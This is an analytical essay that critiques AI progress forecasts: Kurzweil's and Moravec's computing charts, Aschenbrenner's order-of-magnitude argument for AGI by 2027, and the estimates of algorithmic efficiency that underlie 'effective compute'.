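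This kind of chart also puts the singularity at whatever year the chart was compiled. If the gaps between milestones are proportional to their age, the number of milestones per year is proportional to 1/age, which goes to infinity as age goes to zero. Kevin Kelly observed in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kevin Drum, who agreed with most of Kurzweil's argument, noticed that the line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart.

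Kurzweil told Drum that nobody can validly extend a log-log line, and repeated the point in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He wrote that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis and reasons to think growth will not saturate. He had drawn the milestones only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

He was right about extending the line, but in his reply he gave up the countdown in the chart's title, and the invented list undermines the historical claim that remains. Kurzweil's chart of how long the telephone, television and mobile phones took to reach mass use is better evidence of acceleration, because it has an ordinary time axis and measures something definite.

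Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, takes the milestones more seriously. He finds that they follow a *hyperbola*, a curve that, unlike an exponential, reaches infinity at a definite date, and says that Kurzweil did not notice this. But the invented list also follows a hyperbola, so the shape alone cannot show whether the pattern comes from a real historical law or from the way people make such lists.

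Kurzweil's main defence was that the line did not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend.

Modis had collected those lists and thought much less of them. All the data came from two of his articles. One of his original fourteen lists came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet with its own dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

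Even fifteen truly independent lists would not have answered the objection. If all the compilers remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, their lists will all produce the same straight line.

The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of milestones, which includes successively narrower groups containing humans: mammals, primates and the family Hominidae. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers notes that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so cows kept pace with primates for the first few billion years of the chart, and asks, "Were they on course to the Singularity?" Tracing the ancestry of any living species can produce branches that are closely spaced near the present and widely spaced further back. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends were just a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrarily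 chosen milestones.

Modis also objected to the *knee* of the exponential, the point where Kurzweil says growth becomes explosive. An exponential has no such point. When Modis drew one curve at four different vertical scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7, and on a logarithmic axis it vanishes. Kurzweil agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argues that its effects become dramatic once it passes some threshold. For example, a few thousand scientists noticed when the internet doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, while the doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed society. That is reasonable, but the threshold then has to come from knowledge of what the internet does, not from the chart.

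Modis was less careful with his own forecast. He judged where the knee had appeared in world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and concluded that growth after a knee is always less than a hundredfold. But he had just shown that the position of a knee depends on the scale of the graph, so he had little basis for using it to predict how much growth would follow.

### How the forecasts have fared

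Kurzweil predicted in a 2001 essay that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. The online post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists four chips sold around that time that delivered 5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000. The forecast was too high by a factor of 150 to 400, even counting low-precision operations in full. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a later assessment that uses Kurzweil's data, also finds a shortfall of about two orders of magnitude.

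Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions per second by about 2030, and the same chips had roughly reached that level by 2023, if one low-precision operation counts as one instruction. He succeeded where Kurzweil failed almost entirely because their estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 200. In 2006 Kurzweil himself gave a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ for the brain.

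In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) accepts Moore's law but questions the animal labels attached to it. He says defenders of the chart usually reply that the labels may be slightly misplaced, but that this shifts the date by only a year or two. On Kurzweil's curve, two OOMs of uncertainty about the brain shift the date by about six years, and by many more if growth is slower.

Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil's formula implies. The formula gives growth of 0.33 OOMs a year in 2023, a doubling time of 11 months. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023 is about half that rate, a doubling time of 1.7 years. The two measures are not identical, because Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money buyers spent on them. If the slower rate continued, $1,000 would not buy computing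 power equal to Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for a human brain until the mid-2030s.

The chart nevertheless remains popular. The investor Steve Jurvetson extended it to cover 128 years in *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), which had 11 million views on X.

Kurzweil never thought that hardware alone would be enough, and he expected researchers to find the software by studying the human brain. In 2006 he wrote that they would work out the brain's operating principles within about twenty years. He argued that this was feasible because the brain's design is specified by the genome, which compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Myers replied that the genome contains only molecular tools, not a design, and that the brain takes shape as cells interact during development. Twenty years later, in 2026, the leading AI systems are neural networks trained on text, images and other data, and their developers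 did not build them by copying a brain.

Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He kept it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), along with 2045 for the singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has said that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...". It is too early to judge the prediction, but it looks far less eccentric in late 2026 than it did in 1999.

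In 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his other predictions at 86%, but some independent estimates were much lower. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that many of his predictions for 2009 had failed by 2012 but had come true by 2020, and concludes that he tends to be right about the direction and too optimistic about the speed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* complains that many of the predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to prove false. The 2001 hardware forecast is an exception because it gave a number, a price and a year. *Halfway to the Singularity* observes that the 2024 book avoids quantified predictions.

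If human-level AI arrives by 2029, cheaper computing will be only part of the reason. Moravec thought AI would not arrive until computers were cheap, because nobody would devote an expensive one to it. But AI companies have spent many times the price of his $20 million supercomputer on single training runs, so computing power for AI has grown much faster than computing power per dollar. Later charts therefore track the total compute used to train a model, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 chart labels its levels with stages of schooling instead of animals.

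## Counting the orders of magnitude: the 2024 argument step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI. He had worked there on the Superalignment team, which studied how to get superhuman AI systems to follow human intentions. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he adds up the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, and then the OOMs he expects between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. The two totals are similar, so he expects another leap in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

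The series spread quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised its clarity and concreteness in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, and by November the engineering college Rose-Hulman was introducing it to students with a set of slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024). Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis. His financial interest is a good reason to check his arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

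### The seven premises

Aschenbrenner's argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The compute used to train leading models grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year.
2. Better algorithms add about another 0.5 OOMs a year, because they reach the same performance with less compute. Training compute multiplied by this gain is called *effective compute*.
3. *Unhobbling* adds more. This is Aschenbrenner's word for gains from tools, prompting, further training and longer reasoning on top of a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text.
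4. Each OOM of effective compute reliably makes models better.
5. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs, and models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler.
6. A similar increase by the end of 2027 will bring a similar jump in ability.
7. A jump of that size from GPT-4 could plausibly produce a model that does the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

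Aschenbrenner counts such a model as AGI. This is a narrower target than a system that can do nearly all intellectual work, but he thinks the difference hardly matters. Once AI can do AI research, he argues, millions of automated researchers could remove whatever obstacles remain.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

His figures for training compute are estimates from Epoch AI:

| Model | Training compute | Increase over the previous model |
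|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 75×, or 1.9 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 27× to 133×, or 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs |

Dividing the last row by the first gives an increase of 2,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.3 to 4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner rounds the low end up slightly, giving 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Epoch AI's single best estimate for GPT-4, which it marks as low-precision, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That gives an increase of 3.7 OOMs, which is within his range.

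He then adds 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms. Four years at 0.5 OOMs a year would give 2. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger version of GPT-2, and GPT-4 finished training in 2022, so he allows that only about two years of progress may count. Together with the earlier 3.5 to 4 OOMs, this gives his total of 4.5 to 6.

The algorithmic figure is the less certain of the two because AI companies stopped publishing their methods. The study he relies on for language models also leaves out progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, as one of its authors told MIT CSAIL.

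Compute grew by 3.3 to 4 OOMs in these four years, or 0.8 to 1 OOM a year, much faster than the long-run rate of 0.5 in Aschenbrenner's first premise. He explains that GPT-2 was a small experiment, while OpenAI used an entire data centre for GPT-3. After that, each larger model needed a new, bigger cluster of chips. The period he uses for comparison therefore includes a burst of growth that he doesn't expect to recur.

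### Why the best guess is five and not four

At the stated rates, compute and algorithms together grow by 1 OOM a year, or 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000) in four years. But Aschenbrenner's best guess for the four years after GPT-4 is about 5 OOMs (a factor of 100,000), with a range of 3 to 6.

The range comes from adding 2 to 3 OOMs of compute to 1 to 3 OOMs of algorithmic gains. His best guess for algorithms is about 2 OOMs, so reaching a total of 5 would take about 3 from compute. But he calls 2 OOMs of compute "very likely" and 3 only "plausible". He estimates that the smaller increase would require a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and the larger one $100 billion or more.

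Counting the years properly removes most of the discrepancy. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 4.8 years before the end of 2027. In a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner counts from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. He extends the trend of 0.5 OOMs a year from that date, which puts the largest cluster 2 OOMs above GPT-4's in about 2026 and 3 OOMs above it in about 2028. By the end of 2027 the increase would be 2.7 OOMs, and adding 2 for algorithms gives 4.7.

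| Way of counting | Compute | Algorithms | Total OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rates for four years | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stated rates from March 2023 to the end of 2027 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Stated rates from August 2022 to the end of 2027 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Aschenbrenner's low estimate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Aschenbrenner's best guess | about 3 (implied) | about 2 | about 5 |
| Aschenbrenner's high estimate | 3 | 3 | 6 |

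So the fifth order of magnitude comes mainly from counting about five years of growth as four. This isn't a serious error in itself, and Aschenbrenner describes the cluster figures as very rough. But his argument depends on the next increase being about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he puts at 4.5 OOMs or more. Without the fifth OOM, the next increase falls below that range.

The choice of start date also affects the pace. If the next jump is measured from August 2022, the previous one should be measured up to that date, about three and a half years after GPT-2. Effective compute then grew by 1.3 to 1.7 OOMs a year before August 2022 and would grow by about 0.9 a year after it. Even if his best guess is exactly right, growth slows by between a quarter and a half.

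To give a sense of scale, Aschenbrenner says that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company in 2027 will be able to train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so 5 OOMs would cut the time to 1.3 minutes. At the low end of his range it would take over two hours, and at the high end about eight seconds.

In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Epoch AI), Lee (2025) expects one Microsoft site to have enough computing power for over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, or about one every three hours. If algorithms improve by another 2 OOMs, that becomes one every two minutes. A data centre could therefore realistically supply the hardware part of the best guess, though companies don't have to use all that capacity for one model.

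### How much unhobbling adds

Aschenbrenner considers unhobbling the hardest part to quantify, and his evidence for its effect comes from separate results. Human raters preferred a small model trained on their feedback to an untuned model more than 100 times larger. Prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results on mathematics problems by more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would have. On a set of tasks from the evaluator METR, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time and the released version 20%. Better training and tools later raised this to nearly 40%.

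These results are good evidence that base models have abilities that users don't see at first. But they are hard to add together, because each one uses a different test to convert a different kind of improvement into an equivalent amount of compute. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aschenbrenner estimates past unhobbling at about 2 OOMs, with very wide error bars.

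The same summary raises the possibility that he counts some gains twice, once as better algorithms and once as unhobbling. Double counting is unlikely in the language-model study behind the 0.5 OOMs a year, because the study doesn't measure the coding and mathematics skills that unhobbling improves most. It is more likely in another of his examples, in which the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, fell by nearly 3 OOMs in two years. The early model needed 64 attempts at each problem, and a later one needed far fewer. Some of that saving probably came from training models to reason better, which Aschenbrenner would class as unhobbling.

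For the future, he puts most weight on letting models think for longer. He assumes a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to several months, an increase of 4 OOMs.

To convert this into training compute, Aschenbrenner borrows a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more compute during play improved performance as much as 1 OOM more in training. By that rule, 4 OOMs of extra thinking equal about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He presents this as a possibility, and it needs caution. A program can tell whether more thinking has helped in Hex because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but much of a researcher's work offers no such test.

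Unhobbling matters most for the last premise. Aschenbrenner expects a "drop-in remote worker", rather than a better chatbot, to replace a researcher. It would learn a company's documents as a new employee does, use a computer, and work alone on a project for weeks. Increasing effective compute alone would produce only what he calls expert chatbots.

### The school-age labels

Aschenbrenner bases the labels on what impressed people about each model when it came out. GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-3 could write simple marketing copy and do basic arithmetic. GPT-4 could write complicated code and beat most high-school students on their exams. He calls comparing AI with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", and says GPT-4 was better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks but unable to do others.

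In *AGI by 2027?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high-schooler. He wrote that it did some things better and some worse, but very few reliably, and that he wouldn't have hired it as a lifeguard or a restaurant worker even if it had a robot body. Kannegieter similarly argued that a high-school student can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can almost certainly be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief.

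Some of the weaknesses these critics list barely apply to the models of late 2026. They still count against the labels, because the argument depends on GPT-4 having been at high-school level in 2023, regardless of later progress.

Mental age is a useful idea for children because their abilities develop together. If a teenager can write a good history essay, we can safely assume that she can also follow a long set of instructions, remember yesterday's conversation and notice when she is confused. GPT-4 could write the essay but could not do all of the other things. A reader can therefore infer little from its label about abilities nobody has tested, and those abilities matter when the next label is "AI researcher". GPT-2 also differed from a preschooler in that it learned nothing lasting after its training ended.

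Aschenbrenner answers that GPT-4's "raw intelligence" was mostly there and that hobbling explained most of its failures. METR's results partly support this, since the same base model did much better with good tools and training. But the answer also makes the "smart high-schooler" label hard to test, because GPT-4's successes are taken to confirm it while its failures can be attributed to hobbling.

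His own table of thinking time, in which GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few minutes, suggests that the model was more like a knowledgeable person who has to give up on every problem almost immediately. High-school students can work on a science project for weeks. Measured by the length of work it could sustain instead of by exam scores, GPT-4 was much further from being able to do a researcher's job.

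### Whether the same increase brings the same jump

The claim that each OOM makes models better rests on scaling laws, which Aschenbrenner says have held over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. These laws describe errors in predicting text, so he adds that performance on practical tasks also follows clear trends, which can usually be seen by "finding the right log-log graph". His example is GPT-4's performance on coding problems, which followed a consistent trend over 6 OOMs of compute when OpenAI plotted the average logarithm of the pass rate.

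This is reasonable evidence that more compute helps, but much weaker evidence about how much. An analyst who can try several measures will often find one that gives a smooth line, and a line can be perfectly smooth while each step along it brings only a small practical gain. Aschenbrenner predicts the size of the next jump from a single precedent, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and more of the increase in that jump came from hardware than he expects next time.

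Marcus doubted that the next jump was on schedule. He wrote in mid-2024 that GPT-4 had existed by August 2022, and that he couldn't think of any measure on which a newer model had improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on the best models of 2020.

OpenAI's next step is awkward for both of them. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100 times with each numbered generation, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. Lockwood (2026) offers an explanation in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. He supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft, and writes that the model OpenAI built at great expense to succeed GPT-4 "wasn't very good". He gives no measurements, so his account is an informed opinion and doesn't test the scaling laws.

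Yet abilities kept rising. Epoch AI compared benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements both times. It used the benchmarks people cared about at each time and warns that no single objective measure exists, so the comparison can't establish that the two jumps were equal.

These findings support Aschenbrenner's conclusion more than his method. Models improved a great deal without the expected hundredfold increase in training compute, probably because of better training and longer reasoning, both of which he had said were important. Counting OOMs of training compute was therefore a poor guide to when the improvement would come, and no comparable count exists for unhobbling.

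### The chart as persuasion

Aschenbrenner's best-known chart plots effective compute on a logarithmic left axis, with the school-age labels on the right. The line passes through GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 and, extended to 2027, reaches the level of an AI researcher or engineer.

Like Moravec's animals, the labels give readers a familiar comparison, since everyone knows the difference between a preschooler and a teenager. They also make the next stage seem to follow naturally, because children grow up without anyone having to explain how. Aschenbrenner strengthens this impression by joking that AI is developing at three times the speed of a child, has just finished high school and will soon take the reader's job.

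Marcus objected that the double vertical axis "presupposes its own conclusion". The calculation on the left axis doesn't measure how far a high-school student is from a researcher. Aschenbrenner chose that distance when he placed the label, and if he had placed it higher, the same line would have reached it years later. Moravec had at least roughly estimated how much computing each animal's brain did, whereas the school stages have no such estimate behind them.

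Marcus also called every data point imaginary, which is too harsh. The compute figures are published estimates, and the chart's caption describes it as rough. Other critics call Aschenbrenner's charts sketches, which is fairer. This chart combines estimates of compute, looser estimates of algorithmic progress and labels that aren't based on measurement, but its gridlines and years make all three look equally reliable.

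The chart's labels include the effects of unhobbling, although according to the caption the chart leaves it out. People judged GPT-2 as a base model, but they called GPT-4 a "smart high-schooler" based on a chatbot that had been through further training. The chart therefore credits the growth of base models with a gain that came partly from unhobbling. The stated omission also makes the forecast look cautious, because a reader may assume that the true line is even steeper.

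Aschenbrenner writes that believing in AGI by 2027 "doesn't require believing in sci-fi", only "believing in straight lines on a graph", and elsewhere he urges readers to trust the trendline. This framing makes doubting the conclusion seem like doubting a graph. But a person can accept that compute will keep growing at 0.5 OOMs a year and still reject the school-age labels, or doubt that a model at the next level could do research, because the chart doesn't settle either question.

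### The caveats

Aschenbrenner says the error bars are large. His range of 3 to 6 OOMs runs from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of a million. He says the forecast could fail if the long trends break, deep learning hits a real limit, or unhobbling stops short of producing an AI coworker. He also says a breakthrough could bring AGI sooner. In an addendum, he argues that growth will slow after the early 2030s, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it may take much longer.

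He gives the most space to the *data wall*, the point at which developers run out of text to train on. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. A large public archive of the web contains about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates, and research suggested that repeating the same data stops helping after about 16 passes. He writes that without a new approach, progress would level off despite the huge investment, and he sees "a very real chance" of this.

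He still expects companies to get past the data wall, partly because insiders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are confident. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* rightly calls this very weak evidence, since the head of an AI company would be unlikely to tell investors that progress was over.

Aschenbrenner's better argument is that models skim their training data once, while a student works through a textbook slowly, tries the problems and learns from mistakes. He points to AlphaGo, which first copied human experts at the board game Go and then surpassed them by playing against itself. Kannegieter replied that most real tasks, unlike Go, have no clear winner. Companies have since trained models in a similar way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so Aschenbrenner was right about part of the problem. Kannegieter's objection still applies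 to work that is hard to score.

Kannegieter also complains that the caveats come after much firmer claims. The chapter's claims do vary in strength. Aschenbrenner opens by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", later writes that "we are on course" for it, and mentions the large error bars shortly afterwards. He gives no probability that would help a reader choose between these claims.

Someone who gives each of the seven premises a 90% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all seven together a chance of about 48%. The premises aren't independent, and rapid unhobbling could make up for slower growth in compute, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A chance of about one in two is enough to make AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, but most people would understand "on course" to mean a much higher chance.

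## Effective compute: putting hardware and ideas on one axis

Aschenbrenner's count adds hardware growth, which engineers measure in FLOPs, to improvements in training methods, which don't start out in that unit. *Effective compute* puts both on the same scale by expressing a better method as the amount of compute an older method would need to match the new model.

### The definition and a worked example

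The conversion requires a reference method and a fixed level of performance. If the reference method needs *C*₀ FLOP to reach that level and a newer method needs *C*₁, the newer method's *multiplier* is *C*₀ / *C*₁, and

effective compute = training compute × multiplier.

Suppose a developer uses ten times as much hardware and adopts a method that needs a third of the compute for the same result. The multiplier is 3, so effective compute rises 30 times. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), that is 1 + 0.48, or about 1.5.

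"Method" here includes the design of the network, the training procedure, the split of compute between a larger model and more data, and usually the quality of the data.

The example assumes that the new method still needs only a third of the compute after the hardware has grown tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay by Anson Ho, illustrates this by plotting capability as a line against the logarithm of training compute. If the saving is the same at every scale, a better method moves the line to the left without changing its slope, and a forecaster can safely add the OOMs from hardware to the OOMs from algorithms.

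### Estimating the multiplier

The most direct approach is to pick an old model and measure how little compute newer methods need to match it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

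The answer depends heavily on the level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the halving time at different levels of accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. It was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80% and only 0.67 months at 88%. An old method can reach an easy level with somewhat more compute, so new methods seem to add little, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard level. Hernandez and Brown had already warned that some comparisons would give astronomical numbers without much meaning.

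Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one formula to many models at once, extending an existing dataset of 124. In their formula, accuracy depends on a data term and a compute term, and the compute term is

constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute).

One year of progress has the same effect as raising the natural logarithm of compute by 0.159 / 0.154, or 1.03, which is a 2.8-fold increase in compute. Repeatedly resampling the data gives an estimated average doubling time of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

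Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a similar approach to text, and Aschenbrenner relies on their result. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, another standard collection. Their starting point was a scaling law in which error has one part that shrinks as the model gets larger and another that shrinks as the data grow. They added a yearly improvement to each part:

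error = *A* × *e*⁻ᵃᵗ / *N*ᵅ + *B* × *e*⁻ᵇᵗ / *D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), *D* is the amount of training data and *t* is time in years. The fit shows how much larger *N* and *D* would have to be to match the improvement from a year of better methods. Better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

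These central estimates are 0.40 OOMs a year for images and 0.43 for language, slightly below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. The interval for language corresponds to 1.0 to 3.2 OOMs over four years, almost exactly his range of 1 to 3, so he represented the uncertainty fairly.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about long extrapolations. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, approximately, between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain. Compute and methods had improved together, which made their effects hard to separate. The formula also keeps the exponents α and β fixed, so it assumes that better methods shift the curve without tilting it. When Ho and colleagues let the exponents change over time, the formula predicted held-out results almost as well, so they couldn't tell from the data whether better methods also tilt the curve.

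The formula also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that it could badly bias the estimate, and Ho calls his argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Testing methods at different scales

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained their own models instead of relying on published ones. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

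If the separate gains multiplied together, the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer. Its measured efficiency was 7.9 times the LSTM's. In OOMs, the separate gains add up to 1.34, but the measured gain was 0.90, so adding them overstated progress by nearly half even at a single scale.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. Error scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's curve was steeper, so its advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at one level of error to 29 times at a lower one. Most of the smaller changes had almost no effect on the slope.

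Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Multiplier at 2023 scale | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× | 2.55 |
| Better split of compute between model size and data | 3.7× | 0.57 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 0.41 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 3.53 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in OOMs, and both help more at larger scales. Most of the decade's apparently steady progress may therefore come from two inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

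The exact multipliers are uncertain because the largest LSTM in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the curves extend about five OOMs past that. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. More careful tuning of large LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The evidence that the slopes differ is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

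### Two curves with different slopes

A simple invented case shows what a difference in slope does to the count. An old and a new method perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP. From there, error falls with compute to the power −0.06 for the old method and −0.08 for the new one:

| Error, relative to the start | Old method needs | New method needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1 |
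| 0.58 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 |
| 0.33 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100 |
| 0.19 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 |

The new method's multiplier depends on how much compute is used, ranging from 1 for a student with 10¹⁶ FLOP to 1,000 for a company with 10²⁵. Someone who measured the multiplier as 10 in a small experiment and applied it to the company's largest model would estimate its effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, when the correct figure is 10²⁸.

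Growth in effective compute also depends on which method is used as the reference. Suppose the company uses the new method throughout, invents nothing further, and increases its training compute by 3 OOMs, from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Measured against the old method, effective compute rises by 4 OOMs, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and a chart would show the extra OOM as algorithmic progress. Measured against the new method, effective compute rises by 3 OOMs and algorithmic progress is zero. The models and their errors are the same in both cases.

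Gundlach and colleagues find the same contradiction in their fitted curves. Across a series of modern Transformers trained with more and more compute, algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a slightly simpler Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains how this can lead forecasters to mistake one method's growing advantage for a steady supply of new methods.

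This matters most if hardware growth slows. In Aschenbrenner's sum, halving the growth of compute lowers the total from 1 OOM a year to 0.75, because algorithms still contribute 0.5. But if the company in the example stopped at 10²⁵ FLOP, its apparent algorithmic progress would stop as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In its model, investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, so growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute, and halving compute growth halves it too.

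*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as a formula,

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the developer has more compute.

The same paper also gives the best reply, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If chips had been scarce, they might have looked for methods that help small models. The historical pattern therefore doesn't prove that algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which a few scale-dependent inventions can't easily explain.

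### Newer estimates of the yearly rate

Other recent studies mostly find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much that score rises with compute. The score rises by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models' scores also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what compute explained. That yearly gain equals the effect of 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 units, and *e*¹·⁷⁷ is about 6, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold each year.

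That result depends heavily on the slope. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The study also assumes the same slope at every scale, because its data were too sparse to test whether the slope varies.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and draws a line through them. The line implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Ho points out that lines through a handful of models can produce ridiculous results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that saving every month would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 244 million in a year.

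Matching existing models is also easier than surpassing them. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. It reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but doesn't by itself let developers reach the new level of ability that an AGI forecast requires.

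Ho's own best guess, in the Epoch AI essay, is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He finds this rate hard to reconcile with the models, because it implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two fairly similar networks released almost six years apart.

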